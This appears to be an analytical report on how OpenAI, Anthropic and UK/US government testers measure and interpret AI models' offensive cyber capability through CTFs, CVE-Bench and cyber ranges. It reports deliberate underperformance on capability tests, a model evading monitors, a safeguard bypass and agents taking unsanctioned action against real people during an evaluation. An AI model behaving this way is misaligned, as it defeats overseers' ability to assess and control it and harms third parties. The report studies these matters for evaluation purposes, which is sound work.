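| Cyber range | Any success in 16 attempts | Defenders who could interrupt the attack, and the clutter of a network that people use |

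The scoring rules strongly affect the results. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has a 72% chance of getting credit under the CTF rule and an 81% chance under the range rule, but would average only 10% under the CVE-Bench rule. A high CTF score therefore shows what a model can do with a dozen tries, and only CVE-Bench, of the three tests, penalises unreliability.

OpenAI calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If a model falls short on one, OpenAI can place it below High, using the low score as an upper bound on the model's capability. Excelling on all three does not establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

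That rule is sound only if a High model would need to excel on every test, and if the testers got close to the tested model's best performance.

### The jump from 27% to 76%

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% on CTFs, up from GPT-5's 27% three months earlier. OpenAI attributes much of the model's improvement in cybersecurity to compaction, which lets it continue a task after filling its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). OpenAI trained the model to do this and let it use up to ten windows in the tests. The rise therefore reflects both greater skill and the ability to keep working for longer.

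Irregular's outside tests, taken alone, would have suggested that the new model was no better than GPT-5. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. Irregular's testers had little time to experiment with compaction, but that may not explain all of the disagreement with OpenAI's results, because the two companies used different tasks.

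Even at 76%, the CTF score was below the level OpenAI associates with potentially High capability, as was the CVE-Bench score. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, recommended placing the model below High. Irregular thought the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but this was weak support for the decision because Irregular had not been able to use the feature that mattered most. The advisory group seems to have seen the problem, since it asked OpenAI to keep making sure that outside testers could elicit the model's capabilities and to make its own tests harder.

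### Whether High capability requires consistency

GPT-5.2-Codex had the best CTF result OpenAI had recorded, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold because its CVE-Bench results were not consistent enough. The company argued that even occasional mistakes are incompatible with hacking operations on the scale that High describes.

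This is a good argument about attacks on live networks, where one mistake can alert a defender, but it is much weaker for finding flaws in a copy of a program, where a failed attempt uses only computing time. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex, the average cost per success was $5.90 for vulnerability research and $32.80 for simulated network attacks. Those figures include failed runs, so an attacker who can get a success for $5.90 has little reason to care how many attempts it took.

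A model can reach High either by automating whole attacks or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. Consistency seems necessary for the first but may not be for the second. If it isn't, a low CVE-Bench score could not rule out High.

OpenAI's judgement may still have been right. Irregular's challenges are self-contained exercises, so cheap successes on them don't show that GPT-5.2-Codex could find flaws that matter to real attackers. The model also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks. That failure seems a better reason than a few errors on web applications to doubt that it could automate whole attacks.

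### What changed in February

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched GPT-5.2-Codex on CTFs. The settings were the same as in the two earlier cards, with 16 runs per challenge and credit for a success in 12 attempts. The CTF score therefore cannot explain why OpenAI put one model below High and treated the other as High.

On CVE-Bench, the new model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 runs, so the gap is about three runs. Chance would often produce a gap that size. If OpenAI had not changed its CVE-Bench threshold since December, the new model passed it and GPT-5.2-Codex missed it with scores that differed by only about three runs.

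The difference was larger on the cyber range, where the pass rate rose from 53% to 80%. But OpenAI had added four scenarios since December, so the February percentages can't be compared with earlier ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max dropped from 82% in the December card to 60% in February's only because it failed all four new scenarios. Scoring the old and new scenarios separately gives a fairer comparison.

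| Model | Passed, of the 11 older scenarios | Passed, of the 4 new scenarios | Pass rate on all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% |

On the older scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more than the model from November. One of GPT-5.2-Codex's eight passes is doubtful because it relied on a route the designers had not intended. OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed the scenario.

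GPT-5.3-Codex also found unintended routes. In two scenarios, it discovered that a logging service exposed secrets. OpenAI fixed the problem and kept testing. The model then solved one scenario as intended and failed the other. The table records those results.

How the model passed is more informative than how many scenarios it passed. In one new scenario, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and exploit the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. In an older scenario that no previous model had passed, it kept an operation going over an unreliable connection. A CTF prompt would have told the model what to analyse, so a CTF score could not have shown either ability.

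Irregular again found a smaller change. GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks (86% against 68%), slightly worse on vulnerability research (72% against 75%) and about the same on evasion. It solved nothing in CyScenarioBench. The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran the older model with different agent software, but these results alone would hardly have justified a new classification. OpenAI cautiously relied on the more worrying results from its own cyber range, although it could have cited the CyScenarioBench failures as evidence that the model was below High.

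### "Cannot rule out" as a standard

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, but it treated the model as High because it had passed all of the "canary thresholds", the scores on three tests that serve as warning signs. This decision reflects the limits of the tests as much as the model's ability, since the tests were no longer hard enough to rule out that capability.

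OpenAI applied the safeguards required for High capability to GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not claim that the model had removed the bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The model is therefore not proof that a CTF score in the high seventies amounts to High capability.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, since nobody can try every way of eliciting a capability. Canary thresholds make the standard workable by setting the scores at which this doubt begins to affect the classification. The outcome then depends on where OpenAI sets the thresholds, and the cards do not state them. Assuming OpenAI left both unchanged between November and February, a reader can infer that the CVE-Bench threshold was probably above 87% and no higher than 90%, and that the CTF threshold was above 76%.

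OpenAI also takes a cautious approach to one kind of measurement uncertainty. In its biology tests, it counts refusals as correct answers when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. On one 60-question test, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 63%, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The warning level is an expert baseline of 80%, which Astra exceeds only when refusals are counted as correct. The adjusted score is close to a true upper bound on what the model would have scored in that setup without refusals.

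### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

CTFs played no part in the decision about Astra. OpenAI had retired its CTF set and CVE-Bench because they were saturated. Sol had already solved nearly all of the CTFs, yet OpenAI judged it to be below Critical, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether Astra had reached that threshold.

On 7 August OpenAI said it had concluded the night before, based on evaluations from "the past few days" and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical capability. It gave no scores and described no canary thresholds for Critical. It responded immediately with isolated testing environments, stronger protection for the model's weights and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The standard it had used in February did not require it to prove the capability before acting.

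By 1 September OpenAI had the proof it wanted. It says it based its conclusion on all its evidence together, but most of its benchmarks start from known flaws. The zero-day condition for Critical requires a model to find unknown flaws in hardened systems. The expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system came much closer to testing that, so they deserve most of the weight.

OpenAI required the model to work without human intervention in those tests. Security researchers usually steer an AI agent by pointing it at a promising part of the program and stopping it from following dead ends. Here the experts could supervise only for safety and to check the results, and could not offer ideas or influence the direction of the research. Astra got an initial goal, the source code and builds of the target, and standard research tools.

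OpenAI says that in the browser test, Astra produced a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a web page file. In the operating system test, it found several unknown flaws within 12 hours and used one to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. In both tests, Astra completed the work that Sol had failed to complete in VulnLMP.

The condition also requires that Astra can do this in "many" systems and at every level of severity, but there is less published evidence for that. OpenAI describes successes against two hardened targets but does not say how many others Astra attempted. Even if OpenAI had picked two targets at random and Astra had broken both, Astra's success rate across similar targets could still be as low as 22%. The zero-days from other tests suggest wider ability, but many of those targets were less well protected.

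OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the finding as what Astra can do "with the right tools and access". This wording presents the finding as a lower bound, which fits the tests well.

### Irregular's failure to break hardened targets

Irregular reached a more moderate conclusion about the same model, that malicious use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target but did find serious capability below that level. Astra discovered a flaw in the then-latest release of a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run its own code on the server.

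OpenAI's successes should count for much more than Irregular's failures as evidence of whether Astra can break hardened software at all. A capable model will often fail in a particular setup, but a model without the capability should almost never produce a working exploit that experts can verify.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the chance that Astra has the capability is 50% before any testing. A capable model would succeed in OpenAI's test 50% of the time, and an incapable one would appear to succeed 1% of the time because of a test error. A capable model would fail against Irregular's hardest targets 70% of the time, and an incapable one 99% of the time. One success multiplies the odds that Astra has the capability by 50, and one failure reduces them by less than a third, so the chance after both results is 97%.

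If an incapable model would appear to succeed 20% of the time, however, the same two results give only 64%. The estimate therefore depends on whether the success is real, so it matters that OpenAI's experts had Astra repeat the browser attack on the official release. OpenAI has also reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they exist. Outsiders cannot yet check because OpenAI is withholding the product names.

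One success shows that Astra can break a hardened system, but it is little evidence of how often Astra can. Irregular's failures therefore count for more against the claim that Astra can break many such systems. Irregular was a second team, and its failure against several well-protected targets is a reason to think the successes may not extend very far. The two companies may also be using "hardened" differently, and neither defines it precisely.

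Better evidence on the other route to Critical, novel attacks from a high-level goal, came after the decision. CyScenarioBench had offered some support in September, because Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios at least once. AISI then tested Astra on its hardest range. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. With eleven successes in eleven completed runs, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate on that network is 76%.

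The later GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. OpenAI, not AISI, classifies models under OpenAI's framework, and a range result is not itself a classification. But OpenAI could hardly use this test to argue that GPT-6.2 Astra falls below Critical, since the model did at least as well as one already at that level.

### Anthropic's safeguards without a cyber threshold

Anthropic's models also outgrow its tests, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. If a Claude model solved every task in Cybench, the CTF benchmark that Anthropic cites, the result would therefore have no consequence under the policy. At OpenAI, a comparable result in late 2025 would have met one of three conditions for treating the model as High.

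Anthropic covers hacking in a separate compliance framework rather than in its main safety policy, but it still restricts help with hacking. For example, it reroutes security questions from Claude Fable 5. A developer can evidently decide that a model needs safeguards without having a threshold in its main safety policy.

This approach has some merit because Anthropic can tighten its safeguards gradually as evidence builds up, without first deciding whether a percentage amounts to "removing bottlenecks". Anthropic also has less reason to search for a test that its newest model still fails, whereas OpenAI needed such a test to keep Sol below Critical.

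But outsiders have fewer commitments to hold Anthropic to. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed its three tests, OpenAI's rule obliged it either to show that the model was below High or to apply the safeguards. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, no cyber score creates a similar obligation for Anthropic. A saturated test also can't show whether the next Claude model is slightly or much more capable, so the case for leaving the safeguards unchanged depends on harder tests and on Anthropic's judgement.

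### Who has to prove what

OpenAI presumes that a model is below High until it passes the canary thresholds. After that, the company presumes that the model may be High unless OpenAI can show otherwise. This rule was already in place in November, but no model met its conditions until February.

Moving the burden of proof makes sense because proving danger before acting would mean waiting for someone to find a setup in which the model succeeds, and attackers might find it first. Proving that the capability is absent is harder, but the developer is best placed to try because it has the best access to the model. Since missing a dangerous capability could do much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions, it is reasonable to act before danger is proven.

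Showing that a model lacks a capability may be getting even harder, because models can underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated GPT-5.3-Codex before release. According to OpenAI, Apollo found that the model sometimes held back on questions about its capabilities in areas such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. By September, OpenAI was reporting that Astra could underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those tests, so the result doesn't show that Astra tends to do this on its own.

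Even a small chance of deliberate underperformance can change a decision. In the earlier example, good elicitation cut the chance that a model that failed the test was over the threshold to 1.3%. If one capable model in ten also hid its ability, that chance would rise to 3.7%. A developer that considers underestimation 50 times as bad as overestimation would clear a model only if the chance were below 2%, so the failed test would no longer be enough.

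The burden should not move too early, though, or the label would no longer show which models are dangerous. OpenAI avoids this for now by requiring warning signs first. For instance, none of Astra's biology scores reached the company's warning levels for Critical, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

### The developer as its own judge

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, set the passing scores, ran most of the evaluations and decided what the results meant. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but it is part of the company, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. A developer in this position could keep a model below a threshold by setting a high passing score, choosing a test the model does badly on or stopping elicitation early.

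The record doesn't show that OpenAI did any of this. Its two most important decisions favoured caution. In February it imposed safeguards without definitive evidence, and in September it declared Astra Critical although an outside tester had seen no success against fully hardened targets. Both decisions inconvenienced customers, and the second came after OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. A company interested only in publicity would not need to delay its own work, though calling a model dangerously capable may also be good advertising.

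OpenAI's decisions in November and December are more open to criticism. It placed two strong models below High using passing scores that it did not state in the cards, and in December it relied on a consistency requirement that may not apply to every way a model can qualify as High. Another developer could reasonably have decided that GPT-5.2-Codex's results did not rule out High. If OpenAI was mistaken, the mistake lasted only seven weeks, until it released GPT-5.3-Codex with the High safeguards.

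Outside testing is less useful when the developer controls access. In November, Irregular had the right model but too little time to use compaction properly. In September, it tested Astra without the public internet access that OpenAI gave its own experts. There can be good security reasons for such limits, particularly after July, but when outside testers fail under them, the failure is weak evidence about whether the company has read its own scores correctly.

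OpenAI could answer much of the criticism and still make the decision itself. It could publish the passing scores before testing a model, report how many hardened targets the model attempted as well as how many it broke, and give at least one outside team the same tools and budget as its own experts. Outsiders could then at least check whether OpenAI had followed its own rule.

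## How government testers report what their results bound

Government institutes can do some of the outside checking that a developer's own process lacks, but they write for a different audience. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, which publishes advice for businesses.

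AISI usually doesn't say whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, and it cannot stop a release. It gets access to major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the government's latest plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers.

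A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs an upper bound on what the model can do. A government that wants companies to fix their networks needs only a lower bound, because a model that can break into networks like theirs is reason enough to act. Overestimating the model does less harm in the government's case, since most basic security advice is worth following anyway. AISI's reports are therefore much better at stating lower bounds than upper bounds, and a developer can't rely on them alone to rule out a capability.

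### CTF scores and The Last Ones

AISI tests specific hacking skills with a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. That comparison put Mythos Preview at 68.6%, perhaps because the set of tasks was slightly different.

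| Model | Expert-tier CTFs | Runs that completed The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given separately | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 3 of 10 (first reported as 2 of 10) |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview on the expert tasks is too small to mean much. The percentages in the later comparison fit a total of 105 runs, such as 21 tasks with five runs each. If AISI did 105 runs, the lead was three runs. The range results are also uncertain. Three completions in ten runs are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%.

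GPT-5.4 succeeded in about half of its expert CTF runs but never completed The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Its CTF score was a reasonable lower bound on its skill at separate tasks, but not on its ability to carry out a whole attack. Partial progress through the simulated attack is also informative. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished it either, but completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview.

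AISI called Mythos Preview "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone has gained access to the network. "At least" marks the result as a lower bound. AISI added that its ranges "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling", and that models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. It therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

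In May, AISI gave an even more exact example of how to read one of its results. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's own setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble the tasks in the suite. AISI explained separately, not in the example, that the token limit makes this estimate too low.

### The Zero Energy range

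Once models were completing weakly defended networks, AISI could learn little more from them, so it built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC helped review the security design.

The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on individual machines that detects and blocks attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, AISI stresses that it did not plant a route to the goal.

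A model starts on its own machine, connected to the network but without login details. It succeeds if it recovers a secret value belonging to the main administrator account of the research section. Recovering this value clearly proves success, as capturing the flag does in a CTF, but the range doesn't have a CTF's planted flaw.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
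| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The one-sided 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate in this setup is 78%. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted twelfth run as a failure would give that model a lower bound of 66%, so AISI's decision to exclude the run hardly affects the conclusion.

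The token budget mattered much more. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, according to Help Net Security's summary of AISI's technical report. With the 50 million token limit that AISI uses for expert CTFs, at least half of those successes would have been failures.

### Which way each caveat points

AISI's technical report lists many limitations. Some make the result too high as an estimate of what would happen in a real attack, and others make it too low.

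| Test condition | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Too high for the public versions, but suitable for measuring underlying capability |
| No security team to notice and respond | Too high for a company that has one |
| Some Windows protections off, including one that guards stored login details | Too high for a network that uses them |
| Starting position inside the network, by mistake | Too high for an attack from outside |
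| Internet access off | Too low for an attacker who is online |
| Limited budget, AISI's own agent software, no human help | Too low for an attacker with better resources |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Too high for a fully updated network, though many real ones are no better |
| No cloud services, ordinary users or old systems | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because real networks differ from the range in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. An attacker may get in through a careless employee or a forgotten old server, and Zero Energy has neither. But most organisations rely on cloud services and cloud-based security tools, which the models did not face.

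One condition can matter more than all the others, so counting the rows on each side would be a mistake. A model that always succeeds when there is no security team might almost always fail against a good one. Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, which suggests that a security team could make a large difference.

More tokens or better agent software cannot raise a success rate that is already 12 out of 12. They could make the attack faster or cheaper, or let the model succeed on a harder network. Zero Energy therefore sets a lower bound on what these models can do, but its pass rate can no longer show improvement.

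Tests with the safeguards turned off don't measure how safe the public version is, so AISI investigates that separately. When it tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI disclosed that a configuration problem had prevented it from checking the final version. Presenting the earlier failure as a result for the final version, or assuming that the update had worked, would have been misleading.

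Testers have a good reason to keep AI agents off the internet, so this restriction will probably remain one reason their results underestimate hacking capability. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation.

### Whether the misconfiguration undermines the floor

AISI called its findings "a conservative estimate" that people should read as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It also said the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it had shared. (A "conservative" estimate of capability is a low one. Readers who are used to conservative assumptions about risk, which are high, could easily take it the wrong way.)

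A misconfiguration in the range's router makes this claim harder to accept as it stands. AISI had meant the models to break into the machines on the outer edge of the network first, but the error let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI acknowledged the models had started from "a position of assumed compromise".

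If GPT-6.2 Astra could get through the outer machines 60% of the time, it would have completed at most about 7 of 12 runs on the range as AISI intended it. If it could never get through them, it would have completed none. In both cases it would have completed all 12 on the misconfigured range, so that result is not a lower bound on its ability to attack this network from outside.

The result is still a sound lower bound for an attack that begins inside the network. AISI's main reason for expecting more capability also holds, because it concerns what the models did after reaching the internal systems. The router mistake can explain how they reached the hardened services, but not how they defeated them. The models formed hypotheses about the services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

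The perfect record also suggests that these models could take over somewhat harder networks from an inside position, because a range that a model solves every time is unlikely to be exactly at the limit of its ability. Neither their record on this range nor their inventiveness after the shortcut shows whether they could get inside in the first place.

The mistake weakens AISI's claim of rapid progress less. Models in The Last Ones also started inside the network, so placing the Astra models inside by mistake made the starting positions more alike. The Astra models succeeded against much stronger protections, which supports the claim that capability has risen since April.

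The mistake may not weaken the comparison with Sol either. If Sol started from the same position, the mistake cannot explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. Sol's failure would then be slightly stronger evidence of inability, because the range was easier than AISI had intended.

The shortcut was realistic, since real companies misconfigure their routers and an attacker would certainly use it. But AISI's headline claim is about a hardened network, and this one was less hardened than its designers thought.

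AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test two starting positions, one outside and one inside. That should show how much of the attack the models can do without the shortcut.

### The forecast that failed

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, Engadget reports. But a model solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete.

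AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, an article from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare. If forecasters had fully corrected for their earlier mistakes, they should sometimes have overestimated progress. Repeated underestimates suggest that they were still correcting too little, which is another reason for a safety margin to allow for faster progress.

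However, AISI's prediction was for the range it thought it had built, and the models solved a version with a shorter route. The intended version might have gone unsolved for longer. The pattern of forecasting errors is worrying, but the size of this one will be uncertain until AISI runs the corrected version.

Both Astra models solved every completed run, so only time and cost still separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra's, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An institute can get more use out of a range that took five months to build if it publishes time and cost alongside the pass rate.

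Adding defenders would be another way to make the tests informative again. In April, AISI said it would develop ranges with active monitoring, attack detection on individual machines and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automated protection, but nobody responds to an attack. AISI can therefore say little about companies with good security and people watching the network, which may be the kind governments most want to know about.

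### The NCSC's reading for real networks

The NCSC had to decide what the result meant for organisations whose networks AISI had never tested. The claims in its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) were more measured than the title.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Both warnings follow from the test, which involved one network and no security team.

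Haigh then went beyond the test, saying it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK enterprise networks on their own. He based this partly on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so a model that can defeat it could plausibly defeat some of them.

Haigh used separate knowledge about real networks to relate them to the range, and hedged the conclusion accordingly. This is a good way to extend a lower bound to real targets. "Some share" is also a modest claim, since it would be true if the models could break into only one network in a hundred. Someone deciding how much to spend on defence would want to know whether the share is 1% or 50%, which can't be determined from a test on one simulated network.

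AISI points out that attackers targeting even a vulnerable network would have to get past the model developer's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access, and avoid or outpace the network's defenders. The safeguards offer less protection once open-weight models reach similar ability. Haigh expects this to happen during 2027, because AISI's work suggests that open-weight models are 4–6 months behind the best closed ones.

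A gap measured in months gives defenders a rough deadline. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a lag of 4–6 months would put comparable open models between January and March 2027. But the lag depends on the test. AISI found that one recent open model was 4 months behind on narrow tasks, where it performed like a closed model from February 2026, and 7 months behind on longer cyber ranges, where it performed like one from November 2025. Zero Energy is a cyber range, so the longer lag may be the better guide. That would move the date to about April 2027, which would hardly change the advice.

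Haigh recommended fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, taking unneeded services off the internet and practising incident response. He admitted that none of this advice was new. He also advised organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice would still hold if the success rate AISI measured were off by 10 or 20 percentage points.

### The US centre's comparative wording

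The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US government counterpart, instead reported a 2026 cyber finding as a comparison between models. In a preliminary assessment, CAISI and AISI concluded that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, "trails leading US frontier closed weight models" on cyber capability.

This wording ranks the model but doesn't describe what it can do. A ranking has some advantages over a single score. If the token budget lowers both models' scores by 10 points, for example, the gap between them stays the same. Readers can also understand a ranking without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

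But errors don't always cancel out. A low token limit could hide part of the leading model's advantage if that model makes better use of extra tokens. Agent software that suits one model better than another could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Further training by other people could narrow the gap after release.

A ranking doesn't establish whether the trailing model is dangerous. GPT-5.4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 19 percentage points on AISI's expert tasks, yet it succeeded about half the time. If the leaders are far above a threshold, a model that trails them can be above it too. Rankings are fairly useful for assessing national competition, but decisions about safeguards also require the model's absolute results.

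AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking a particular kind of network is more useful for that decision. Its estimates of the lag in months fall in between. They are comparisons, but with particular older models whose abilities AISI has measured, so a reader can look up what those models could do.

### Putting the conditions next to the number

Caveats are of little use if they get separated from the result. Mathur describes Zero Energy as a "weakly defended" network with stronger controls, but AISI used that phrase for The Last Ones. Infosecurity Magazine says the results show that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may well be true, but AISI announced Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models.

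A tester can make such mistakes less likely by stating the main conditions in the same sentence as the result, such as the starting position and whether anyone was defending the network. Readers can then see which claims the result supports without reading the technical report.

The number of runs matters just as much when a model fails. A report that Sol did not solve the range in any attempt could describe 3 attempts or 30. The upper bound on the tested success rate would be 63% for 3 attempts and about 10% for 30.

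For GPT-6.2 Astra's success, a tester could write:

GPT-6.2 Astra reached its goal in 12 of 12 runs on one small, hardened, simulated company network, using a median of 73 million tokens. The model started inside the network and had no human help, and its safeguards and internet access were turned off. Its success rate in this setup is probably at least 78%. That bound is too high for a network with a security team or the Windows protections missing from the test, and it may be too low for an attacker with internet access or better tools. The result sets no lower bound for an attack that starts outside the network.
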